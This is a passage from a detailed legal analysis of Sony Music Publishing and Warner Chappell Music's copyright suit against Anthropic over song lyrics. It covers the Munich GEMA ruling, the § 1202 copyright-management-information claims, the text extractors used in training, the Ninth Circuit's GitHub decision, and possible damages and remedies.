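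Sony and Warner sued 25 days after Anthropic filed that motion, using the same lead lawyers as the Concord plaintiffs. The timing and the shared lawyers may explain why they named the six songs from the user records. Naming them makes the August complaint stronger than the one in *Concord II*, although Anthropic can object that six examples do not support a claim over tens of thousands of songs.

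Anthropic will probably also repeat the argument it made against BMG in October, when it asked Judge Lee to dismiss the claim over answers from models released after the first Concord complaint of October 2023. It did not ask her to dismiss the claim over answers from older models. BMG also had six examples, but all came from a Concord investigator's 2023 declaration, and BMG itself said that later models have stronger guardrails, according to PayAuthors.

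A similar motion in the August case would cover fourteen of the sixteen listed Claude models, all but Claude 1 and Claude 2. The publishers' examples improve on BMG's because they come from real users. But the publishers should identify at least one answer from a recent version of Claude, and preferably several, to keep the newer models in the case.

### The Munich ruling against OpenAI

A German court has already decided some of these questions. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely for GEMA.

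The court held that lyrics memorised by a model are reproductions, even though they are stored only as parameters. The lyrics were too long, and ChatGPT's answers too similar to them, for the match to be a coincidence, and users could recover the lyrics easily. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data and operated the models.

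OpenAI relied on a European exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court held that the exception did not cover memorisation, because a lasting copy goes beyond analysis. According to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*, the court also noted that GEMA had opted out of such mining.

American law might lead to the same conclusion on whether a model contains a copy. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed "by any method" and from which people can perceive it, including with a machine. A model that reliably reproduces a lyric seems to fit that definition fairly well. A US court would still have to consider fair use, which could excuse the copy inside the model. It would also apply the rules on volitional conduct to the model's answers.

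Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the model in the London case did not store the pictures, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the songs.

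The Munich judgment was not yet final when The Next Web reported on the Sony and Warner suit, so a higher German court could change it. Even a final judgment would not bind an American judge. The publishers can cite it to show how another court handled evidence like theirs, but they will still have to prove which of their own lyrics Claude memorised.

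## Removing titles, credits and copyright notices

Count IV concerns copyright management information, such as the title, credits and copyright notice that normally appear beside a lyric. The publishers allege that Anthropic stripped this information from its training texts, and that Claude then gave users lyrics without it. Lawyers often call this the DMCA claim because Congress passed the relevant law, 17 U.S.C. § 1202, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The law allows separate damages of up to $25,000 per violation.

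### What the law forbids

Section 1202(c) defines copyright management information as certain information "conveyed in connection with" a work, including the title, the names of the author and copyright owner, the contents of a copyright notice, and the terms for using the work. The information needs no special format, so a writer's name typed above a lyric can qualify.

However, the information must belong to the work. If the notice at the foot of a lyric page names only the website, Anthropic could argue that it identifies the site and not the song. The publishers say their licences require lyric sites to display the proper information, but they do not reproduce a page that does.

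They make two claims under § 1202(b):

- **Removal, § 1202(b)(1).** Anthropic intentionally removed or altered the information without permission.
- **Distribution, § 1202(b)(3).** Anthropic distributed copies of the songs, knowing that somebody had removed or altered the information without permission.

A shop that knowingly sells prints from which somebody else has cut the photographer's name could be liable for distribution but not removal.

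Both claims have two requirements about the defendant's state of mind, which courts call "double scienter". First, the removal must be intentional or, for the distribution claim, the defendant must know about it. Second, the defendant must know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that its act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. A magazine that licenses a photograph and intentionally crops out the credit to fit the page meets the first requirement but not the second, because there is no infringement to conceal.

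The Ninth Circuit enforced the second requirement in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic's software for estate agents stripped identifying data from photographs of houses while processing them. The photographers argued that this made infringement harder to detect. They lost because they had no evidence that removing the data was likely to lead to infringement or hide it.

That case is an obvious precedent for Anthropic, since it also involved software that deleted information during routine processing. But the photographers were worried about infringement by other people, while the publishers say Anthropic was hiding its own infringement. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020) that a defendant's own infringement can satisfy the second requirement, and Judge Lee cited that decision in *Concord I*.

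### A lyric page after extraction

Before training a model on a web page, a developer usually runs a text extractor, a program that tries to keep the page's main text and discard the rest. The reader view in a web browser does much the same thing.

Suppose a licensed lyric site displays "Last Ferry", the imaginary Nell Marsh song from the discussion of Claude's answers. An extractor that kept only the lyric would treat the page like this:

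| Part of the page | Copyright management information? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Menu with links to charts and artists | No | Removed |
| "Last Ferry" | Yes, the title | Removed |
| "Written by Nell Marsh" | Yes, the author | Removed |
| "You took the last ferry in my winter coat, / Now half the town is colder than the boat." | No | Kept |
| Links to other songs | No | Removed |
| "© 2018 Harbour Lane Music" | Yes, the owner and the notice | Removed |

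The web page is unchanged, but Anthropic's new file contains two lines of verse and no sign of who wrote or owns them. The removal claim is about making that file. If Claude memorised the lines and later gave them to a user without a credit, the publishers would call that distribution.

Real extractors are less tidy. One might keep the title, or throw away the lyric because its short lines look like a menu. Three of the tools in the complaint work in different ways:

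- **jusText** divides a page into blocks and judges each by its length, its share of links and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. It suits researchers who want ordinary sentences for studying language.
- **Newspaper** looks for the body of a news article. It also tries to identify the headline and the authors, and returns them separately from the text.
- **Dragnet** uses machine learning. Its developers trained it on pages whose main content people had already marked.

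Newspaper helps the publishers' case a little because it lets developers save the title and authors along with the text, so discarding them is a choice. But jusText's documentation describes a rule that discards any block containing the © symbol. jusText's creators were building collections of text for linguists, which suggests that removing copyright notices was a normal part of cleaning web pages before anyone trained Claude.

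The publishers allege that jusText left a "© 2019" notice in place, which is puzzling given that rule. A different version of the tool or an oddity in the page's code could explain it.

### The messages of May and June 2021

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that Mann, Jared Kaplan and other senior Anthropic staff compared jusText, Newspaper and a similar tool called Readability in May 2021. In June, the month of the LibGen download, Mann and Kaplan decided against jusText because it left too much "useless junk", which the publishers say included copyright notices in page footers. The publishers also quote a message in which someone called Newspaper "a significant improvement".

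The publishers cite Judge Lee's October 2025 order in *Concord I* for that last quotation, but she was repeating the Concord plaintiffs' allegations, which she had to accept as true at that stage. The publishers may well be right about what the message says, but her order does not establish it.

The two accounts of the message also differ. According to the order, the test page contained footnotes, an owner's name and a copyright notice, and Newspaper removed all three. Sony and Warner leave out the footnotes, which makes the staff seem more interested in copyright notices. They also say that Newspaper "reliably" removed such notices, which a test on one page could not show. They do not say that the page contained a lyric.

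The publishers think Anthropic wanted to hide its copying. If Claude printed "© 2018 Harbour Lane Music" after a lyric, the owner would have direct evidence that Anthropic had trained on a copy of the page. Anthropic's founders had reason to expect such output. In a 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Amodei, Mann and their co-authors mentioned the capacity of large models "to memorize vast amounts of content". Choosing the tool that removed more notices would make Claude less likely to print one.

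A more ordinary explanation is that a footer may appear on every page of a website. Training a model on the raw pages would use computation to teach it to predict "All rights reserved", and the model might then add the phrase to unrelated answers. The law firm Finnegan quotes Judge Alsup's description of a similar step in *Bartz*, in which Anthropic removed "lower-valued or repeating text (like headers, footers, or page numbers)". The publishers also quote the word "boilerplate" against Anthropic, but it is the usual technical term for such text.

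The publishers say Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic had already used Dragnet and Newspaper to prepare training data at OpenAI. They present this as a history of wrongdoing, and a pattern of conduct is one kind of evidence that could satisfy *Stevens*. But OpenAI named both tools in a paper it published in 2019, which it would be unlikely to do if it was using them to hide infringement.

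The quoted messages fit ordinary cleaning better. An engineer might use "useless junk" to describe text that makes a model worse, and nothing in the quoted words is about lawsuits, copyright owners or detection. The publishers themselves allege that Anthropic removed the information partly because it "generates no value". They may have a stronger case once they see the whole conversation.

An innocent motive might not protect Anthropic, because Section 1202 requires reasonable grounds to know that removal will conceal infringement, not a desire to conceal it. Anthropic could have cleaned its data to improve quality and still have known that Claude would be less likely to reveal its sources. The publishers would also have to prove that this concealed an infringement, which they could not do if training on the lyrics was fair use.

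### How the claim failed and returned in Concord I

Judge Lee dismissed both versions of the claim in March 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the Concord plaintiffs had not alleged specific facts to show that Anthropic intentionally removed information from their songs or, for the distribution claim, that it knew its training process would aid or conceal infringement. She did accept as plausible their allegation that Claude's answers left the information out.

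The plaintiffs then added the allegations about jusText and Newspaper. For that motion, Anthropic did not dispute that it had removed the information intentionally or had distributed lyrics knowing it was missing. It argued only that the plaintiffs had not shown why it did so, or that it had reason to know this would hide infringement.

In October 2025 Judge Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let both claims proceed. She relied on allegations that the founders knew models memorise and repeat their training data, and that they chose the extractor that removed more copyright information. From these together, she inferred that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know the removal would conceal its own infringement. She did not decide whether it would also conceal infringement by Claude's users.

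She relied partly on an earlier ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which Judge Chhabria had allowed a similar claim to go forward. He later rejected that claim after finding that Meta's training was fair use. She distinguished *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which authors had made only general allegations and had not claimed that ChatGPT reproduced their books without the copyright information.

The dates weaken her reasoning. The Concord plaintiffs rely on Anthropic's internal memo about memorisation, but it was written in August 2023, two years after the extractor comparison, so it cannot show what Mann and Kaplan knew in June 2021. The GPT-3 paper is better evidence of what they knew then, while the memo may help with models that Anthropic trained later.

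Anthropic now disputes that it removed copyright management information (CMI). In its April 2026 motion for summary judgment, it wrote that after almost two years of discovery the plaintiffs "have not identified a single work in suit from which Anthropic removed CMI", according to MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026). Anthropic also says the plaintiffs have not proved either part of the state-of-mind requirement.

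This challenge is more serious than the one Judge Lee rejected in October 2025, when a plausible account of how Anthropic processed web pages was enough. At summary judgment, the plaintiffs need evidence that Anthropic processed their songs that way.

### The Ninth Circuit's GitHub decision

On 16 September 2026, nineteen days after the publishers sued, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a similar claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Miller, 2026). GitHub hosts software projects, many of which others may reuse if they keep the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI had trained the coding tools Copilot and Codex on millions of these projects. Anonymous programmers alleged that the tools could reproduce their code without the notices.

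Judge Jon Tigar had dismissed the claim in 2024. He held that § 1202(b) covers only identical copies, and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). Under this "identicality" rule, a copy with the information removed must be identical to the original work (Sinatra, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, 2024). Other trial judges had declined to adopt the rule, and Judge Tigar let the programmers take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the rest of their case was over.

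The Ninth Circuit also held that the claim failed, but for a different reason. Judge Miller wrote that the tools do not remove information from a copy of an existing work but "instead create new works that never contained that information". On the court's view, Copilot is more like someone who recites a poem without mentioning the author than someone who tears the author's name off a printed copy.

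That holding does not require a copy to be identical to the original. In one respect it is worse for plaintiffs than Judge Tigar's rule, because the programmers lost even though they had alleged that Copilot sometimes produced identical copies. Under the holding, omitting a credit does not count as removing it, even when an AI model's output exactly matches the original.

The Authors Guild and several publishers' groups had supported the programmers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation that also filed a brief, welcomed the result. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called § 1202 a "narrow provision" that the programmers had tried to stretch into a new source of liability.

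The reasoning is convincing for code that a model assembles from common patterns. It is less convincing for a song that Claude recites in full, because a word-for-word copy of an old lyric is not a new work in any ordinary sense. The publishers can argue this, but they will have difficulty distinguishing the programmers' case, because the programmers also alleged identical copies.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether removing notices from training data violates § 1202, because the programmers raised that "input" theory too late. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* emphasises this procedural failure, but the court also rejected the claim about the tools' output on the merits.

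Judge Lee's October 2025 ruling on the removal claim relied on Anthropic's training datasets, and *GitHub* does not affect that reasoning. Her ruling on the distribution claim, in the same order, depended on lyrics in Claude's answers and is now much harder to defend.

### Anthropic's use of GitHub in the other music cases

Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision in *Concord I* and offered to file a short brief on it. The Concord plaintiffs had not asked for summary judgment on their § 1202 claim, so she can either rule for Anthropic on that claim or leave it for trial.

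Anthropic's motion to dismiss the § 1202 claim in *Concord II* was pending when the Ninth Circuit decided *GitHub*. Law360's summary of the 4 November ruling does not mention whether Judge Lee dismissed that claim. If she did, *GitHub* is the most likely reason, because it was the most important change in the relevant law after she let the *Concord I* claim proceed. In that case, the plaintiffs could try again by focusing on training data.

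Anthropic's motion against BMG on 13 October shows how it may respond to that approach. It asks Judge Lee to dismiss the whole § 1202 claim. PayAuthors reports three arguments:

1. Under *GitHub*, Claude's answers are new works from which Anthropic removed nothing.
2. BMG has not plausibly alleged that Anthropic removed information from BMG's own compositions during training.
3. BMG has not plausibly alleged the necessary state of mind.

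Only the first argument comes directly from *GitHub*. The second is probably the most important for Sony and Warner, because it applies to training data, where *GitHub* does not help Anthropic much. The third may be hard to win before Judge Lee if BMG's allegations about the extractors resemble those she accepted in *Concord I*.

### How the August complaint compares

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege in their complaint that Anthropic removed copyright management information by "generating text that copies Music Publishers' lyrics verbatim while omitting the CMI". The Ninth Circuit has since held in *GitHub* that an omission of this kind is not a removal, so Judge Lee will very probably dismiss that part of Count IV if Anthropic asks her to.

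The distribution claim over Claude's answers has a slightly better chance. The publishers also allege that Anthropic removed the information from its training files, knowing that Claude would memorise the lyrics and repeat them without credits. They could argue that the answer is a copy of the cleaned file, so the removal happened before Claude wrote anything. That argument is difficult because the Ninth Circuit described a model's output as a new work, although it did not consider that sequence.

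Two other theories are weak for reasons unrelated to *GitHub*. The publishers say Anthropic distributed songs "by copying training datasets", but copying a file onto one's own computers does not distribute it to anyone. They also say Anthropic removed copyright information while torrenting. But BitTorrent checks each piece of a file against a fingerprint, and a piece with a notice deleted would fail the check. Also, Count IV covers the songs in Exhibit B, while the torrenting counts cover those in Exhibit A.

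The allegation that Anthropic stripped credits from scraped lyric pages is much stronger. The publishers identify the people who chose the tools, give the dates, and name two websites whose licences require credits. This is at least as detailed as the account Judge Lee accepted in October 2025. But the publishers don't name any song whose title or copyright notice Anthropic removed, so Anthropic can repeat its second argument from the BMG case.

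The publishers also have little evidence about Anthropic's current practices. They say it uses the same techniques "today", including for its latest models, but the messages they cite are from 2021. Their account of The Pile has another problem, because EleutherAI had already run jusText on its web pages, so any notices missing from those pages were probably gone before Anthropic downloaded it. In that case, Anthropic would not be liable for removing them, and using the files internally would not count as distribution.

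The publishers most need evidence that credits were removed, and they could get it without knowing anyone's motives. Common Crawl's archives are public, so the publishers can search them for old copies of Musixmatch or LyricFind pages that show a song's title, writers and owner. In discovery, they can ask for Anthropic's cleaned version of the same page. If that version has the lyric but not the credits, they will have evidence of removal for that song, and they can repeat the comparison for other songs in Exhibit B.

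## How much money is at stake, and the other orders sought

The publishers want up to $150,000 for each infringed song and up to $25,000 for each violation of the law on copyright management information (CMI). They do not ask for a particular total, which would depend on how many songs and violations they prove and how much a jury awards for each. Music Business Worldwide estimates that Anthropic could theoretically owe billions of dollars. The publishers also want the court to restrict Anthropic's use of lyrics and order it to disclose its training data and destroy copies.

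### Damages for each song

A copyright owner who wins can choose between two kinds of damages. The first is the owner's actual loss plus the infringer's profits from the infringement. To recover profits, the publishers would have to prove Anthropic's gross revenue. The Ninth Circuit held in *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex* (2004) that a copyright owner also needs some evidence that the infringement helped produce the revenue, which would be hard to show for one song among billions of texts. Anthropic would then have to prove its expenses and the share of profit that came from other sources.

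The second kind is statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c) (*Title 17—Copyrights*, 2025). A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing. The publishers can choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment, and they almost certainly will.

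The rule of one award per work covers "all infringements involved in the action". Suppose Anthropic downloaded a songbook containing Nell Marsh's imaginary song "Last Ferry", scraped the song from two websites and trained sixteen models on it, and Claude then recited it to a thousand users. Her publisher would still get only one award for infringement, though the repetition might persuade a jury to make that award large.

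The statute leaves the amount to what "the court considers just", but in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) the Supreme Court held that either side may insist on a jury. C. Elvin Feltner, who owned television stations, won that case after a judge had awarded $8.8 million against him, but the jury at his second trial awarded $31.68 million.

The publishers have demanded a jury. Jurors can consider the owner's losses, the infringer's gains, how badly the infringer behaved and what amount would deter others. The law review article *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* notes that the Copyright Act gives little guidance on choosing a figure within the range.

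### What makes infringement wilful

In the Ninth Circuit, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights, or deliberately avoided learning about them. The publishers allege wilfulness in every count. Mann's messages and Judge Alsup's findings are good evidence that the LibGen download was wilful.

Wilfulness will be harder to prove for training. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant who keeps using a work after a complaint is not a wilful infringer if it reasonably and honestly believes that its use is lawful. Two federal judges found that AI training was fair use in June 2025, so Anthropic's belief that training is lawful would be hard to call unreasonable even if a higher court later disagreed. In the *Princeton University Press* case about course packs, the appeals court held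 the copy shop liable but threw out the finding of wilfulness because the law of fair use was so unsettled.

A jury could therefore find that Anthropic infringed wilfully when it torrented songbooks but not when it trained Claude. The maximum for a song that appears only in Exhibit B would then be $30,000, rather than the $150,000 in most headlines.

Amodei and Mann face a further uncertainty under Count II. Cox also asked the Supreme Court whether a contributory infringer acts wilfully if it knows that somebody else is breaking the law but does not know that its own conduct is unlawful. The Court decided the case on liability, so it did not need to answer.

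### Registration dates

Under Section 412 of the U.S. Copyright Act, an owner cannot recover statutory damages or lawyers' fees if the infringement of a published work began before its registration took effect, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. The publishers allege that every listed song is registered, but that allegation does not include the dates the registrations took effect.

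The rule is unlikely to affect "Great Balls of Fire", a hit from 1957, but it could affect an older song that a publisher registered only in 2023 if Anthropic had been copying it since 2021. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit treated later infringements of the same kind as a continuation of the first, so registering the work in between did not help the owner.

The publishers argue that each new Claude model is a new infringement, which helps them with the three-year time limit. That argument is harder to use when seeking statutory damages for a song they registered late, because Anthropic could reply that it was continuing what it had started years earlier. The owner could still claim actual damages.

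### Songs in a songbook

Another rule could reduce the number of awards, because "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work for statutory damages. According to IP in Brief's *Here Are Some More Answers to End the Confusion about Statutory Damages* (2010), "confusion abounds" over when this rule applies. If 500 torrented songs came from 50 songbooks and each book counted as one work, the maximum for those songs would fall from $75 million to $7.5 million.

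The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value, and on that basis it has allowed separate awards for episodes of a television series. The federal appeals court in New York looks instead at how the owner issued the work. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it gave two songwriters one award per album because they had sold their songs only as albums. It later allowed separate awards for songs that their owners had also released as singles.

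The trial judge in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (O'Grady, 2020) similarly allowed an award for each song because the record companies sold songs individually through services such as iTunes.

Sony and Warner should do well under either test. They license songs one at a time, and customers can buy sheet music for a single song. Anthropic would have a better argument about songs that the publishers issued only as part of something larger, such as the score of a musical.

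### Illustrative totals

The table assumes, for illustration, 500 songs in Exhibit A and 20,000 in Exhibit B. These are not the publishers' own figures or predictions of what a jury would award.

| Amount per song | 500 torrented songs | 20,000 songs used in training |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (minimum for innocent infringement) | $100,000 | $4 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $375,000 | $15 million |
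| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 million | $600 million |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $75 million | $3 billion |

For 20,000 songs, a finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum damages by $2.4 billion. A jury that found only ordinary infringement would still have to award at least $15 million, even if it thought the publishers had lost almost nothing.

Amodei and Mann face claims only over Exhibit A, so their maximum in this example is $75 million, a fortieth of Anthropic's. They would not each owe a separate $75 million, because when several defendants are jointly liable for infringing a work, the owner gets one award and can collect it from any of them. In *Desire v. Manna Textiles* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed only one award for a fabric design that several companies had infringed, because one company was jointly liable with all the others. Anthropic would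 probably be jointly liable with both Amodei and Mann, so there would be only one award even for a song that was in both LibGen and PiLiMi.

The publishers cannot collect two infringement awards from Anthropic for a song on both lists, because the torrenting and the training infringe the same work in the same lawsuit. If all 500 torrented songs were also in Exhibit B, the two lists would cover only 20,000 works. Having a song on both lists still helps the publishers, because the torrenting could support an award by itself if fair use defeated the training claim. That award would probably be larger than one for training, because wilfulness is easier to prove for torrenting.

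Having several co-owners does not increase the award for a song within one lawsuit. The rule is less clear when co-owners sue separately, as with "Eye of the Tiger", which the Concord plaintiffs also claim. Judge O'Grady expressly left open whether separate cases could together produce more than the statutory maximum for one work.

### What one CMI violation means

Damages for missing credits would come on top of damages for infringement. Under 17 U.S.C. § 1203(c)(3)(B), they range from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of § 1202, but Congress did not define a violation. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music use the statute's wording without saying how they would count violations.

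The simplest method is one violation per song, which gives a range of $50 million to $500 million for 20,000 songs. Other methods produce very different totals:

- If Anthropic removed the credits again for each of the sixteen listed Claude models, and each removal counted, there would be 320,000 violations. The range would be $800 million to $8 billion.
- If the title, the writer's name and the owner's name counted separately, the one-per-song range would triple, to between $150 million and $1.5 billion.
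- If running an extraction program once over a whole dataset counted as a single act, the maximum for that run would be $25,000.

In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania counted violations by the defendant's acts rather than by the number of recipients. The judge treated the news agency's distribution of a photograph to 1,147 subscribers as one violation. Anthropic can use that reasoning to argue that each run of its software counts as one violation. The publishers can answer that each song carried its own credits, so removing them harmed each owner separately.

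A recent verdict shows why the count matters. In February 2026 a jury found that Course Hero, a website where students share study materials, had violated § 1202 in its handling of documents from Post University. It awarded $25,000 for each of 1,458 instances of false copyright information and 1,557 instances of removed or altered information, for a total of $75.4 million. The award for copyright infringement was $114.85, BYU Copyright Blog's *Movement in Post Case* reports. That award covered only five registered works, according to Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era*.

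Course Hero's owner asked the judge to reduce the award or order a new trial, so the amount may change. That case also had stronger facts to support large damages than the publishers have shown so far. Course Hero put its own branding on documents and charged for access to them. The publishers have not yet identified a song from which Anthropic removed a credit.

### Bartz, Cox and Concord II

The *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,000 per book, which is four times the ordinary statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. At the same rate, the publishers would receive $60 million for 20,000 songs, or $1.5 million for 500.

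The publishers have reasons to hold out for more. *Bartz* covered about 480,000 books, so the maximum there was $72 billion, and even a modest rate per book produced an enormous total. The publishers have far fewer works and can demand more for each. They also have claims over training and Claude's answers, whereas the authors settled after Judge Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training. But the authors' bargaining power came from their torrenting claim, and many of the publishers' songs may not have one.

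The $1 billion verdict against Cox is the most dramatic comparison. The jury awarded $99,830.29 for each of 10,017 works, a total within $15 of $1 billion. The jurors almost certainly chose the total first and divided it by the number of works, although the law asks for a figure per work. At that rate, 20,000 songs would be worth almost $2 billion.

The $1 billion award in Cox never became a reliable benchmark. The Fourth Circuit rejected one of the two grounds of liability and ordered a new trial on damages. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding of liability and sent the case back, according to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case*. Neither court held that the amount was too high, but no finding of liability remained to support it.

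An earlier jury in the same federal district had awarded BMG $17,895 per work against Cox, less than a fifth as much, for broadly similar conduct. An appeals court reversed that verdict too, because of an error in the jury instructions. Judge O'Grady thought comparisons between verdicts had little value because each jury hears different evidence. For the same reason, neither side in the Anthropic case can predict an award with much confidence.

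The $3 billion figure attached to *Concord II* is close to the total for 20,517 songs at $150,000 each, which is $3.08 billion. It is not a verdict or an offer. Adding the 714 allegedly torrented songs would raise the total to $3.18 billion, but only if none of them were already among the 20,517.

### Constitutional limits on large awards

If a jury awards far more than the evidence supports, a judge can order a new trial or let the winner accept a smaller award instead. The judge should consider whether the award violates the constitutional guarantee of due process only if those options do not resolve the problem.

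The usual test for whether statutory damages are unconstitutionally high comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). An Arkansas railway had overcharged passengers by 66 cents and faced penalties of $75. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties. It held that statutory damages do not have to be close to the actual loss and are unconstitutional only if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

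Defendants rarely win under that test in copyright cases. Appeals courts upheld awards of $222,000 against Jammie Thomas-Rasset for sharing 24 songs and $675,000 against Joel Tenenbaum for sharing 30. Judge O'Grady also refused to reduce the award against Cox. He emphasised that Congress had capped the award for each work but not the total, and that the jury had awarded about $50,000 less than the cap for each work.

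Anthropic would have a more favorable precedent in California. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, and the minimum damages of $500 per call added up to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that total damages can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each violation is reasonable, though only in extreme cases. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this total was unconstitutional.

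The minimum award set by law was enough on its own to produce the huge total in *ViSalus*, whereas the minimum here for 20,000 songs is only $15 million. Anthropic is also far richer than ViSalus. An award of $3 billion would be about 0.3% of the $965 billion valuation it announced in May 2026, which makes it harder to call the sum oppressive. But the publishers would still have to explain why losing control of one lyric should cost up to $150,000, particularly if the ordinary licence fee turned out to be tiny. Due process seems more likely to limit an award that counted hundreds of thousands of CMI violations.

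### An injunction and an account of the training data

The publishers want a permanent injunction against infringement of their rights in the listed songs or any others. Even if they win, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) requires them to show irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction.

The publishers' licences with AI companies make irreparable harm more difficult to prove, because Anthropic can argue that the licences show the harm has a market price, so money can repair it. The publishers can reply that licensing lets them choose their partners and set conditions, whereas damages paid afterwards do not.

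The breadth of the request is another problem. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and an order not to infringe millions of unnamed songs would do little more than repeat the Copyright Act. An order to block the lyrics of listed songs in Claude's answers would be much easier to write and enforce, and could be modeled on the guardrails agreement in *Concord I*. Naming Amodei and Mann in the injunction would add little while they work at Anthropic, because an injunction against a company already binds officers and employees who have notice of it.

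The request for an account of the training data is more unusual. The publishers want Anthropic to identify their lyrics "and other copyrighted works" in the data, and to disclose how it collected and processed them, who helped, and what its models can do. They cite a section of the Copyright Act for almost every other remedy, but not for this one. Discovery would normally give them much of this information before trial, usually under a confidentiality order.

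An account after judgment could help the publishers find infringed songs they had missed. Anthropic would probably object to revealing trade secrets or listing other people's works. A court that wanted to help the publishers could limit the account to their songs.

### Whether a court could order Claude destroyed

The publishers want Anthropic to destroy all infringing copies of their works under the court's supervision and to file a sworn report on how it did so. Destroying the torrented songbooks and scraped lyric files would be fairly simple. The *Bartz* settlement already requires Anthropic to delete its LibGen and PiLiMi files, unless it has a duty to preserve them as evidence, and this lawsuit is a good reason to preserve them for now.

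It is much harder to decide whether a court could order a trained model destroyed. Under 17 U.S.C. § 503(b), a court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that can reproduce them. The publishers could argue that a model that has memorised a lyric is itself a copy of it, as the Munich court held under German law. They could also argue that Claude, even if it is not a copy, is an article that can reproduce one.

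The publishers ask only for the destruction of "infringing copies", so the second argument goes beyond their present request. It also fits a general-purpose model badly, because Claude can write software as well as recite a few lyrics, unlike a printing plate for a songbook, which has one use. Nobody can delete a single song from a model the way they would delete a file, and existing methods for making models forget text are imperfect, so removing the songs reliably would mean training a new model without them.

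Such an order is conceivable. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs. But that requirement came from a settlement under consumer protection law, and the models were much narrower than Claude.

Section 503(b) also allows any "other reasonable disposition", and courts should avoid "needless waste", according to the congressional report printed with the statute. A judge could order Anthropic to delete the lyrics from its files, keep them out of future training and block them from Claude's answers. That seems far more likely than an order to destroy a model that millions of people use, though the threat of destruction could still affect settlement talks.

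### Lawyers' fees

The publishers also ask for interest and lawyers' fees. A court may award fees to whichever side wins, so the publishers could have to pay Anthropic's if they lose. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2016), the Supreme Court told judges to give substantial weight to whether the losing side's position was reasonable. Both sides have reasonable arguments about training, so a fee award on that issue looks unlikely. The publishers would have a better chance of recovering fees for the torrenting claims if they proved that Anthropic knew the downloads were illegal.
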